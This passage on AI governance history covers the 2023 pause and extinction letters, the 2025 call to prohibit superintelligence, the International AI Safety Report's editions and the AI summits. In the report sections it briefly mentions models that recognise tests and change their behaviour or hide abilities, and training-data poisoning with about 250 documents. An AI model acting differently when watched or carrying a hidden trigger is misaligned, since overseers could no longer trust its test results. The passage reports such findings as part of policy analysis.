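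| Signatures | 31,810 on the organiser's page | Several hundred experts and public figures | 134,015 by August 2026 |
| Known signatories among the six | Bengio, Russell, Tallinn | Bengio, Russell, Tallinn | Bengio, Russell |

Dignum and Rossi were not among the prominent names on either of the 2023 lists. Walsh publicly opposed the pause.

### The six-month pause

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March and made public about a week later, asked all laboratories to stop training AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. It proposed that developers and independent experts use the pause to write common safety rules, and that outside auditors check that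 companies followed them.

Under the proposed pause, companies could have kept selling their existing systems and doing most of their research, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The letter's limit on systems "more powerful" than GPT-4 was vague. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or the computing power it had used, so outsiders could not tell whether a new model exceeded the limit. In the FAQs, the institute wrote "larger" instead, although a smaller model can be more capable than a larger one. A company that stopped alone would have fallen behind its rivals. The signatories therefore wanted a verifiable pause that included every important developer, but the letter did not explain who would inspect the laboratories.

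The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for safety protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and a footnote cited the OECD's AI Principles as legal precedent. The Principles are weak precedent for this because they are not legally binding and their standard is only that AI systems pose no "unreasonable" safety risk, which is much easier to meet.

The signatories also asked for new AI regulators, tracking of the most capable systems and of large stocks of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, audits, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to deal with economic and political disruption. Newspapers mostly ignored these requests. Governments could meet them all without a pause, and some later did.

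Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatures on 29 March, including those of Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. A copy of the list from that day on the education site SchoolsCompared also includes Tallinn, Bengio and Russell. Some early names were fake, and the institute then began to verify new signatories, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. This may be why writers in 2023 reported over 50,000 signatures while the institute's page now shows 31,810.

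### Why people signed

Few of the signatories seem to have expected a pause. Bengio called the hope "slim" in his blog post *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. He wrote that he would probably not have signed such a letter a year earlier, but the unexpected speed of progress had changed his mind. ChatGPT had made competition between companies much fiercer, and he feared they would abandon transparency and caution to keep up. He suspected that many people in those companies wanted regulation, because without it the least careful competitor had the advantage.

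In the post, Bengio worried mainly about what people might do with such systems, from spreading political disinformation to concentrating power. He thought it would be technically wrong to claim that GPT-4 might become autonomous and threaten humanity. He also distanced himself from longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. He argued that long-term risks are more uncertain and that harm to people alive now is more tangible.

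Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked other early signatories why they had signed. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), they emailed the first hundred people on the list with public addresses and nearly all the early signatories from MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none of these people had much hope of a pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter described.

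Some signatories disagreed with most of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. They signed because they agreed that companies were releasing poorly understood models too fast. In a shorter version for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Struckman and Kupiec write that signatories hoped the letter would give cover to developers who wanted to be careful, prompt regulators to act sooner, and give the public a more accurate picture of the technology.

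None of the interviewees would have left AI entirely to the free market, but their remedies ranged from more transparency to controls like those on nuclear weapons. Their worries included misinformation, lost jobs, people's emotional attachment to chatbots and the power of a few companies. Three-quarters of the people Struckman and Kupiec wrote to did not answer, and those who did may have been unusually thoughtful or uneasy about their signatures. Even so, the interviews are a good reason not to assume that everyone who signs an open letter agrees with its text. The signatories interviewed lacked the shared beliefs about causes and remedies that Haas expected of an epistemic community.

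### Walsh, Rossi and the AAAI letter

Walsh had used open letters against autonomous weapons for eight years, but he refused to sign this one. "It won't work. It is the wrong action," he told Plunkett, in *The pause AI movement is remarkable, but won’t work*. He saw no reason to choose six months in particular. He thought the problem was that AI systems were too stupid, not too smart, and that society should concentrate on deploying them carefully instead of stopping research. He believed developers improve a system by letting many people use it in real life. This is a plausible way to find ordinary errors, but it offers little protection against the kind of failure Russell fears, in which the first serious mistake might be impossible to correct.

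Rossi signed a milder letter in April 2023, when she was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. Her name headed a list of 19 current and former AAAI leaders. The signatories first described benefits of AI, such as cancer screening and the prediction of protein structures, and then acknowledged errors, bias, threats to privacy, misuse and effects on jobs. They asked governments to fund research on large models and "insightfully regulate applications", and companies to give university researchers access to their models, but did not call for a halt to any work.

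Regulating applications means making rules for uses such as hiring or medical diagnosis, whereas the pause would have restricted a model before anyone had decided how to use it. IBM, Rossi's employer, also preferred to regulate uses, though the signatories wrote that the views were their own. They used much of the AAAI letter to request resources for researchers like themselves.

Some people signed both letters, including Bart Selman, a former AAAI president. He later signed the extinction statement, as did two other signatories of the AAAI letter, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia.

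### One sentence on extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers said that experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to publicise how many experts took these risks seriously.

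The statement proposes no policy, so people who disagreed about policy could sign it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, although accepting the pause would have stopped their companies' most important work. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also listed executives from Microsoft and Google, professors from Chinese universities, and specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology among the signatories. The organisers verified names by email or personal contact, and noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, was among those who did not sign. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and has long considered such fears exaggerated (DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023)).

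At least six of the people Struckman and Kupiec interviewed about the pause letter, including Vardi, signed the statement on extinction risk. A person can therefore reject nearly all of a detailed letter and still accept that extinction deserves attention. Emanuel Adler, the political scientist who had traced how American strategists brought about the missile-defence treaty, also signed the statement.

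Several signatories were close to government, including the American congressman Ted Lieu, two members of Britain's House of Lords, a former science adviser to the British prime minister and a former UN disarmament chief. In June 2023, the British government chose another signatory, the investor Ian Hogarth, to lead its new taskforce on advanced AI models.

Many in the field disliked the message. In July, more than 1,300 people signed a letter organised by BCS, the British professional body for computing, which called AI a "force for good, not a threat to humanity" (Taylor (2023), in *A.I. experts downplay ‘nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords’*).

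### The dispute over present harms

The best-known criticism of the pause letter came from researchers whose work it cited. The letter's first footnote began with a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, usually called "Stochastic Parrots". On 31 March 2023, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the signatories had directed attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds" and away from harms that companies were already causing. The harms they named were the exploitation of workers and the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

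The four authors, including Margaret Mitchell, insisted that responsibility lies with the people who build AI systems, a point Mitchell made again when she later objected to the OECD's definition. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs. They agreed that unelected technology executives should not decide such matters, but did not want academics to decide them either, since many academics depend on industry money. They thought artists, gig workers, migrants and the people who filter violent material for AI companies should have a say.

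Gebru and colleagues overstated their criticism when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. The signatories asked for watermarks, liability and audits, and raised concerns about propaganda and job losses. But they did not mention the workers who label data or the artists whose work companies use, and they put the "loss of control of our civilization" near the top, so newspapers reported it.

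Other researchers cited in the letter complained to the press, as Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. One was Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, who had written about how existing AI could contribute to existential risk, for example by worsening other global threats. She nevertheless signed the extinction statement, so even some critics of the pause letter saw no need to choose between concern about existing AI and concern about extinction.

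The journal *Nature* joined the criticism that June with an editorial calling for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI was causing harm today, as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. The editorial and the reply from Gebru and her colleagues both depend on the claim that talk of extinction reduces attention to present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that for one version of this claim to hold, investment and hype must have risen, talk of extinction must have caused the rise, and the hype must then have taken effort away from present harms. The second step is doubtful because the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the talk. The paper finds more merit in the complaint about technology executives who warn of disaster, oppose regulation and offer to regulate themselves, which could certainly distract legislators.

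Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about existential risk from AI distract the public from its immediate harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The participants came from the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a research initiative of Zurich's universities. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans beforehand, which makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then reported how worried they were about different risks.

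Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more in any case. The samples were large enough that a strong distraction effect should have been visible. However, reading a few headlines is different from months of news coverage, and the critics were often more concerned with institutions than with individual readers. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the experiments leave open whether such warnings affect funding, regulators' attention or which experts governments consult.

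The evidence is mixed on whether warnings of extinction distracted institutions from present harms. Two weeks after the extinction statement, the European Parliament voted for a complete ban on live facial recognition and for other bans aimed at present harms. Britain, however, built its 2023 summit around the most advanced models and gave much less attention to discrimination and working conditions, as the critics had feared.

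Extinction also seems to be a weak subject for a mass campaign. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. The Center for AI Safety had cited a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. The two results are compatible, since people can believe a danger exists and still do nothing about it. If warnings of extinction had an effect in 2023, they probably influenced officials and journalists more than voters.

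AI experts' concerns are spread across many risks rather than split between two camps. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts and asked which three of 24 risks worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 per cent), the centralisation of power (23.5 per cent) and disinformation (22.1 per cent). Random choice would have given each risk 12.5 per cent, so even the leading concern had only about twice the support expected by chance.

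Critics writing about the global South object to how both sides frame the subject. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither apocalypse nor the usual list of immediate harms adequately describes what poorer countries face. It cites Kenya, which suffered organised misinformation before large language models existed. Almost all the famous signatories of the 2023 letters came from rich countries, although people from China, Brazil, India and several African countries also signed the extinction statement.

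### What governments did in 2023

Silicon Valley did not heed the call for a pause, as Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) put it, and no government imposed a moratorium. But politicians did respond to the letters, and sometimes quoted them.

| Date in 2023 | What officials did | Connection with the letters |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March | Britain published a plan to rely on existing regulators | None, since officials wrote it before the pause letter appeared |
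| 17 April | Twelve members of the European Parliament called for a world summit on AI | They were replying to the pause letter |
| 16 May | US senators questioned Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Senator Richard Blumenthal argued that the rest of the world would not pause |
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the official summary mentioned "existential threats" | Six days before the extinction statement |
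| 7 June | Britain announced an AI safety summit | Sunak had responded publicly to the extinction statement a week earlier |
| 13 September | Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, addressed the European Parliament | She quoted the extinction statement |
| 26 October | Sunak gave a speech on AI before the summit | He quoted it too |

The clearest response to the pause letter came from the European legislators who were negotiating the AI Act. They wrote that they disagreed with some of the letter's more alarmist claims but accepted its central message that powerful AI needed political attention. They asked Presidents von der Leyen and Biden to convene a summit, and promised rules for the most powerful models within the AI Act. National governments had already added general-purpose AI to their version of the Act in December 2022, so the letter cannot have started that work,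 but it may have made it easier for Parliament to go further.

Von der Leyen and Sunak quoted the extinction statement word for word, which is stronger evidence of its influence than if they had expressed a similar idea, but quoting it did not commit them to a policy. Sunak quoted it in a speech in which he said that Britain would not rush to regulate. Von der Leyen used it to support her proposal for an international scientific panel on AI, which the signatories had not asked for. Haas noted that politicians sometimes use experts to justify what they already intend to do, and a statement that recommends no policy is especially easy to use in this way.

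The sequence of events in Britain also makes it hard to credit the scientists with influencing Sunak. He had discussed existential threats with the heads of three laboratories before the scientists published their one-sentence statement, which all three executives also signed. He may have listened to the companies, to Bengio and Hinton, or to his own advisers, one of whose predecessors had signed too. All of them gave him much the same message within a few weeks.

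In the United States, Bengio and Russell testified in July 2023 before the same Senate subcommittee that had questioned Altman. Biden's executive order on AI that October required companies to report on the training of very large models and on large computing clusters, and asked for guidance on labelling synthetic content. Both measures resemble requests in the pause letter, but several research groups and companies had proposed similar ones. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

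A House of Lords committee was less convinced. In early 2024 it concluded that fears about threats to human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, such as cyberattacks and child abuse material, though it did not rule out catastrophe altogether.

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who signed the pause letter, told Analytics India Magazine that he considers it a success because it put safety and risk "on the public agenda". This claim is partly convincing. Governments would have had to discuss AI in 2023 anyway, because ChatGPT had gained a vast number of users within months, but they could have discussed mainly copyright, school essays and jobs. The letters and the fame of their signatories probably helped make loss of control and extinction respectable subjects for heads of government.

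### The call to prohibit superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's statement of 22 October 2025 was almost as short as the extinction statement, but it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition was to remain until there was both broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The statement set no time limit and, unlike the pause letter, did not define what it would prohibit by comparison with an existing model.

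The statement sets two conditions but leaves open how many scientists make a consensus and who would measure public support. Developers might also not know beforehand which training run will produce a superintelligent system, so a workable law would have to apply earlier, based on measures such as computing power or results on tests of dangerous abilities. Russell wrote in a comment published with the statement that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures (The Daily Beast). On that reading, superintelligence would need approval before anyone built it, much as a new medicine needs approval before sale. Bengio stressed the urgency, writing that the most advanced systems could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within a few years.

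The list of supporters was broader than in 2023. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) names Bengio and Hinton alongside the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and five Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety soon counted over 50,000 signatures and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The heads of the leading AI companies, who had earlier called reducing the risk of extinction a priority, did not sign.

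The researchers had gained allies with millions of followers, but most of the new signatories had no expertise in AI. By Haas's criteria, this was a social movement led by scientists, and governments had less reason to treat its appeal as technical advice. A coalition that includes both Bannon and Rice may still be useful in Washington, where an issue associated with one party rarely wins support from the other.

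No major government has prohibited superintelligence. Campaigners use the 2023 and 2025 statements together. The British group ControlAI quotes the extinction statement, and names Altman and other company heads who signed it, to argue that governments should prohibit superintelligence (ControlAI's *Top AI experts say AI poses an extinction risk*). By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. The sentence Altman signed was about priorities and did not call for a prohibition, but because it proposed no policy, campaigners could use it to support their own.

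## The International AI Safety Report and the AI summits

The British government held its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, five months after the extinction statement. Its most lasting product is a scientific assessment now called the *International AI Safety Report*. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both of that year's open letters, has chaired it from the start. As chair he can tell about 30 governments what the evidence on AI risk shows, but the project's rules don't let him use the report to recommend policies.

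### The commission at Bletchley Park

On the second day, 29 countries and the European Union agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. The countries included China, the United States, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the report would summarise existing research, keep to a narrow scope, make no recommendations on policy or regulation, and come out before the next summit. Britain, as host, chose the chair and supplied the secretariat.

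When the government announced Bengio's appointment, it mentioned his Turing Award and his seat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, but not the open letters. The two credentials suited a report that had to satisfy both computer scientists and countries that might have distrusted a purely British project. His public warnings probably counted in his favour too, since the government had focused the summit on severe risks from the most advanced models. But the warnings also gave sceptics reason to suspect that he had already reached his conclusions.

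Ursula von der Leyen had proposed an international scientific panel on AI in September. In October the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called for an AI counterpart to the UN's climate panel. So some report of this kind would quite possibly have appeared under another chair, though it might have looked very different, because the British rules left so much to the chair.

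### Who writes the report and who has the last word

For the first report, the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gave the chair the final decision on scope, writers and wording. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe the review rounds for the second edition. Together, these give the following procedure:

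1. The chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers, and decides what the report will cover.
2. Outside specialists review early drafts.
3. Three groups comment on a combined draft: an advisory panel, whose members governments and international organisations nominate; the senior advisers; and reviewers from companies and civil society.
4. The chair and the secretariat try to settle disagreements within the panel. If they fail, the chair decides, and panel members who still object can ask for a footnote or appendix recording their view.

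The government nominees for the January 2025 edition had varied backgrounds. China nominated a professor at its Academy of Sciences, the United States an official of its Commerce Department, and Japan an executive of Sony. The UK government later wrote that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". This fits the rules as a description of who made the decisions, but it is too strong if it means that officials and companies had no say, since both commented on drafts.

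Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton have been senior advisers to both full editions. But the advisers also include Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who regards AI as a normal technology and doubts many forecasts of catastrophe. His co-author Sayash Kapoor is one of the writers. The contributors to the first edition said they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". They are a broader group than the organisers of the 2023 letters, and they do not share a policy agenda.

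Much AI research appears first as preprints or company documents, so the rules let the writers use high-quality sources other than peer-reviewed journals. In the reference lists, an asterisk marks work published by AI companies, as well as preprints with at least half their authors from such companies. Many citations about the newest models have an asterisk, including most of those on how companies tested their own systems for dangerous abilities. Outsiders often have no independent data on these questions.

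Bengio has continued to campaign while chairing the report. In October 2025 he published an update to it and signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. The 2026 edition states that it does not necessarily represent the chair's views. The report cannot make policy recommendations, but it can present findings that support them. The 2026 edition could not advise governments to make developers use several kinds of safeguard at once, but it could say that layering them "offers more robust risk management", from which a legislator can easily infer the recommendation.

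### What the editions found

Bengio's team had about six months to prepare a first version for the Seoul summit in May 2024. In a foreword to Bengio (2024), *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, the British government praised the work for exposing significant gaps in knowledge.

By January 2025, 96 experts had contributed to the first full edition. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which result from widespread use of AI. Some harms were already well established, including scams, fake intimate images, biased outputs and violations of privacy. Evidence was gradually appearing for others, such as large-scale job losses, AI-assisted hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control. Some contributors thought these dangers were decades away, while others expected society-wide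 harm within a few years.

The report's most useful idea for governments may be the "evidence dilemma". AI can improve suddenly, while good evidence about its risks takes time to collect. A government that acts early may impose measures that prove useless, but if it waits, it may be too late to prevent the harm. The report described two partial solutions. Developers can commit in advance to stronger safeguards that apply once a test reveals a dangerous ability, or governments can require them to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. The new UN scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs, described the same dilemma in its preliminary report of July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

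The writers finished the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report on 5 December 2024. Before it came out, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had clearly outperformed earlier models on some of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning. It had also done well on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio and many other experts had thought out of reach. Bengio added a note asking readers to bear in mind that AI had improved since the team wrote its risk assessments.

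In the autumn of 2025 the team published two shorter updates because, as Bengio explained, the field was moving too quickly for a yearly report. The October update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), attributed much of the recent progress to training models to reason step by step and giving them more computing power to answer each question. Within a year, the length of the software and reasoning tasks that the best system could complete half the time had risen from 18 minutes to more than two hours, measured by how long they take a person. Results were much weaker in realistic settings, such as a simulated software company where the best agents completed 30 per cent of 175 tasks.

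The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered safeguards. Developers had become better at training models to resist manipulation, but skilled attackers with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. As few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data could make it misbehave in response to particular prompts. But at least 12 companies had frontier safety frameworks, more than twice as many as a year earlier. These documents describe the tests and protections that companies intend to use as their models become more capable.

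The second full edition followed in February 2026, with more than 100 contributors. Bengio and colleagues reported that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. They found no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing. They used four OECD scenarios for the period to 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster progress. They also warned that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. The edition's evidence ends in December 2025 and is now a year old. Its statements about current systems are dated because developers have released much stronger models since then.

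### How the wording changed

Comparing the editions shows how the writers adjusted their descriptions of particular risks as evidence came in.

| Risk | January 2025 | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | "Hypothetical future scenarios"; current AI lacks the necessary abilities | Some models recognise tests and change their behaviour, mainly in laboratory studies | Current AI still lacks the abilities but is improving in relevant areas; models recognise tests more often |
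| Biological weapons | Models show "some ability" to give instructions; one company raises its risk rating from low to medium | Leading companies add safeguards as a precaution | Companies could not exclude that their models might help novices |
| Cyberattacks | AI handles tasks of low and medium complexity; state-backed groups are exploring its use | AI companies report use by criminal and state-linked groups | Both kinds of attacker are "actively using" AI |

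The changes on loss of control are small but significant. The International AI Safety Report no longer called the scenarios hypothetical in its summary, although it still judged that current systems could not cause one. Its new evidence was mostly about testing. A model that recognises a test may behave well during it and differently afterwards, or may hide what it can do, so a good result gives the developer less assurance. This makes a future loss of control harder to foresee, but does not show how likely it is.

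Companies tested whether their AI models could help an amateur build a biological weapon, and the results neither showed that they could nor ruled it out. In one study, language models outperformed 94 per cent of the experts tested at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. But a weapon also requires materials and practical skill, and the International AI Safety Report 2026 still found it difficult to say how far these would hold an attacker back. The companies acted before the evidence was conclusive, which is one way to respond to the evidence dilemma.

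The evidence changed most on cyberattacks, where signs that attackers were interested in AI gave way to reports that they were using it. Much of this evidence comes from AI companies, which can see how people use their own systems. The 2026 summary says that an AI agent in a competition found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". It doesn't mention that these vulnerabilities were synthetic, as the October update had said, meaning that people had created them for the contest. The result is still impressive, but planted flaws may be easier to find than those that programmers leave by accident. Both full editions describe it as uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI.

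### The summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

At Seoul in May 2024, ministers named two potentially severe risks from advanced AI: help with chemical or biological weapons, and systems that evade human oversight. The interim report covered both, but so did earlier discussions, and the Bletchley Declaration had already mentioned misuse and problems of control, so it is hard to credit the ministers' wording to Bengio's team. Sixteen companies also promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, which probably explains part of the increase in frameworks that the team later counted.

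The first full edition came out shortly before the Paris summit of February 2025. In a joint foreword, the French and British ministers for AI wrote that there would be "no adoption of this technology without safety". At the summit, however, President Macron promoted French AI companies, and discussion of risk moved to side events, mainly because of American pressure, according to The Straits Times. Russell was among those who felt the summit had turned from risk to focus on "commercial opportunities".

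About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the Paris declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. Its short passage on safety praised the two earlier summits and noted the companies' voluntary commitments, but did not address the report's findings. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice-President JD Vance had warned in a speech at the summit against excessive regulation and partnerships with authoritarian governments. The British government later said that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

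Neither government refused because of the report, and Britain continued to run its secretariat. The article *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* links the divisions in Paris to geopolitical competition and to powerful models that anyone can download, such as the Chinese DeepSeek-R1. A summary of the evidence could not have removed those causes. Governments that agree AI might help attackers can still disagree about whether regulation would mainly help their rivals.

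American support for the report itself ended a year later. In July 2025 the UK government's notice on the *International AI Safety Report* still listed a lawyer from the US Commerce Department as a panel member. The panel list in the 2026 edition does not include the United States. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. It is unclear whether they objected to the content or were just withdrawing from another international project.

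By Bengio and colleagues' count, the panel still had nominees from 29 countries, including China and Britain, and from the UN, the EU and the OECD. The American decision had little practical effect, because the chair does not need any government's approval to publish. But most of the leading AI companies are American, and their government has the most direct power over them. The remaining countries were also committing to little, since their nominees give technical feedback and do not endorse any policy.

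The British government planned to showcase the 2026 edition at the New Delhi summit that February. Two ministers introduced it with different aims. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, presented a shared understanding of AI as a way to build trust and encourage people to use it. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, connected safety with inclusion and asked for fair access to computing power and data. The summits' official names show a similar shift, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Bengio kept his report on the programme but had little influence over what the hosts wanted to discuss.

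### Narrow scope and few sponsors

The most detailed criticism of the project came from people who wanted it to continue. In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, and Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative held a workshop on scientific assessments of AI. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, praised the interim report and then identified four weaknesses:

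- It covered only general-purpose AI and left out systems such as facial recognition and recommendation algorithms, which already affect many people.
- It examined risks, although many governments care at least as much about benefits. Ireland's nominee had recorded a dissent calling its tone "excessively negative".
- Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich, and Britain had set the rules alone.
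- The writers used published sources and had no way to include classified or company data.

Pouget and colleagues called such limitations inevitable compromises in a new and urgent project. They responded to the charge of narrowness by arguing that no single report could do everything. Involving more governments makes the work slower and more political, and covering more subjects gives them more to disagree about. They proposed two assessments. The UN would produce a broad one with close involvement from its member states, while independent scientists would continue to report every year on the most advanced systems. They considered three hosts for the annual report: the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council, an association of scientific bodies. Each had drawbacks. The OECD, for example, had plenty of experience with expert reports but might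 not be able to include China as an equal partner.

Some of these critics also worked on the report. Kwan Yee Ng helped write the January 2025 edition, and Scott Singer joined the writing group for the next one. Haydn Belfield, who had studied activism by AI researchers, was another co-author.

In 2026 Bengio and his colleagues narrowed the scope further, dropping the chapters on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment to focus on risks from the most capable systems. Bengio explained that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is greatest, and that a narrower report would complement the work of the UN's panel. This plan is close to the division of labour that Pouget and colleagues had recommended, and to the narrow commission of 2023. It is sensible if the UN's experts cover the other subjects well.

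The decision also favoured some ethical concerns over others. It removed bias and discrimination, which matter most to Virginia Dignum and to many critics of the 2023 letters, from the report but kept a separate section on loss of control. Bengio wrote that the change followed extensive consultation. But he and the other writers had full discretion over the content, so the choice seems to have been largely theirs.

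The project has done less to expand its small group of sponsors. Around 30 countries nominated experts in 2024, and slightly fewer do now. The writers have become more international, and reviewers for the 2026 edition included organisations such as the African Centre for Technology Studies. But commenting on a draft gives a country less of a stake than helping to decide how the report works. Britain still provides the secretariat and owns the copyright.

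### The comparison with the UN climate panel

The UK government said that it had based its principles partly on those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but the IPCC gives governments more control. Scientists write its long reports, and representatives of 195 member states approve the summary for policymakers line by line. A government that has accepted every sentence cannot easily dismiss the findings later, and its officials learn the subject during the negotiations. Pouget and colleagues point out two disadvantages: a full cycle takes five to seven years, and critics have accused the panel of softening its predictions to reach agreement. Bengio's team can publish every year, use recent preprints and keep a finding that a government dislikes. But governments can ignore its report without contradicting anything they have approved. Line-by-line approval would probably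 have given the United States a chance to weaken the 2026 edition or delay it past the summit, whereas under the actual process it could only withhold its support. The faster method seems better suited to informing governments about a technology that changes within months, though it does much less to commit them to the findings.

### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. The organisers' priorities are using AI for prosperity and progress, and encouraging trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who led the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, to shape the summit's scientific and international direction. Governments, companies, researchers and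 civil society groups can take part in consultations beforehand. Swissinfo reported that the United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028.

The Swiss organisers did not mention a third edition of the *International AI Safety Report* when they announced these plans in August 2026. Bengio's team has published each edition shortly before a summit, and the Geneva summit comes 16 months after the one in New Delhi. The UK government has agreed to provide the report's secretariat until countries settle on a long-term international host.

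## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

In the autumn of 2024, while Bengio's team was finishing the first full edition of the safety report, the European Commission appointed him and 12 other independent experts to draft a code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Unlike the report, which could not recommend policies, the code describes how companies can meet duties that the AI Act makes compulsory. Signing is voluntary, but the link to those duties makes the code much closer to binding law than the 2019 ethics guidelines were.

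### Why the Act left the details to a code

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models were a late addition, as Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) recount in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attackers.

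The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Meyers and colleagues call this a poor measure of danger, because a developer can now train a small model on the outputs of a large one and get similar abilities with far less computing. Amazon and Microsoft, which the rules affect, supported their project, but the technical objection is sound regardless of that support. The Act does let the Commission designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

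The Act sets out these duties in only a few lines. It requires companies to assess systemic risks but does not specify which tests to run, what result would be too dangerous, or what to do next. European standards bodies could eventually settle such questions, but they work slowly, and in 2024 the methods for testing advanced models were new and changing. Legislators therefore told the Commission's AI Office to arrange a code of practice that companies could use until standards were ready.

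### The chairs and the working groups

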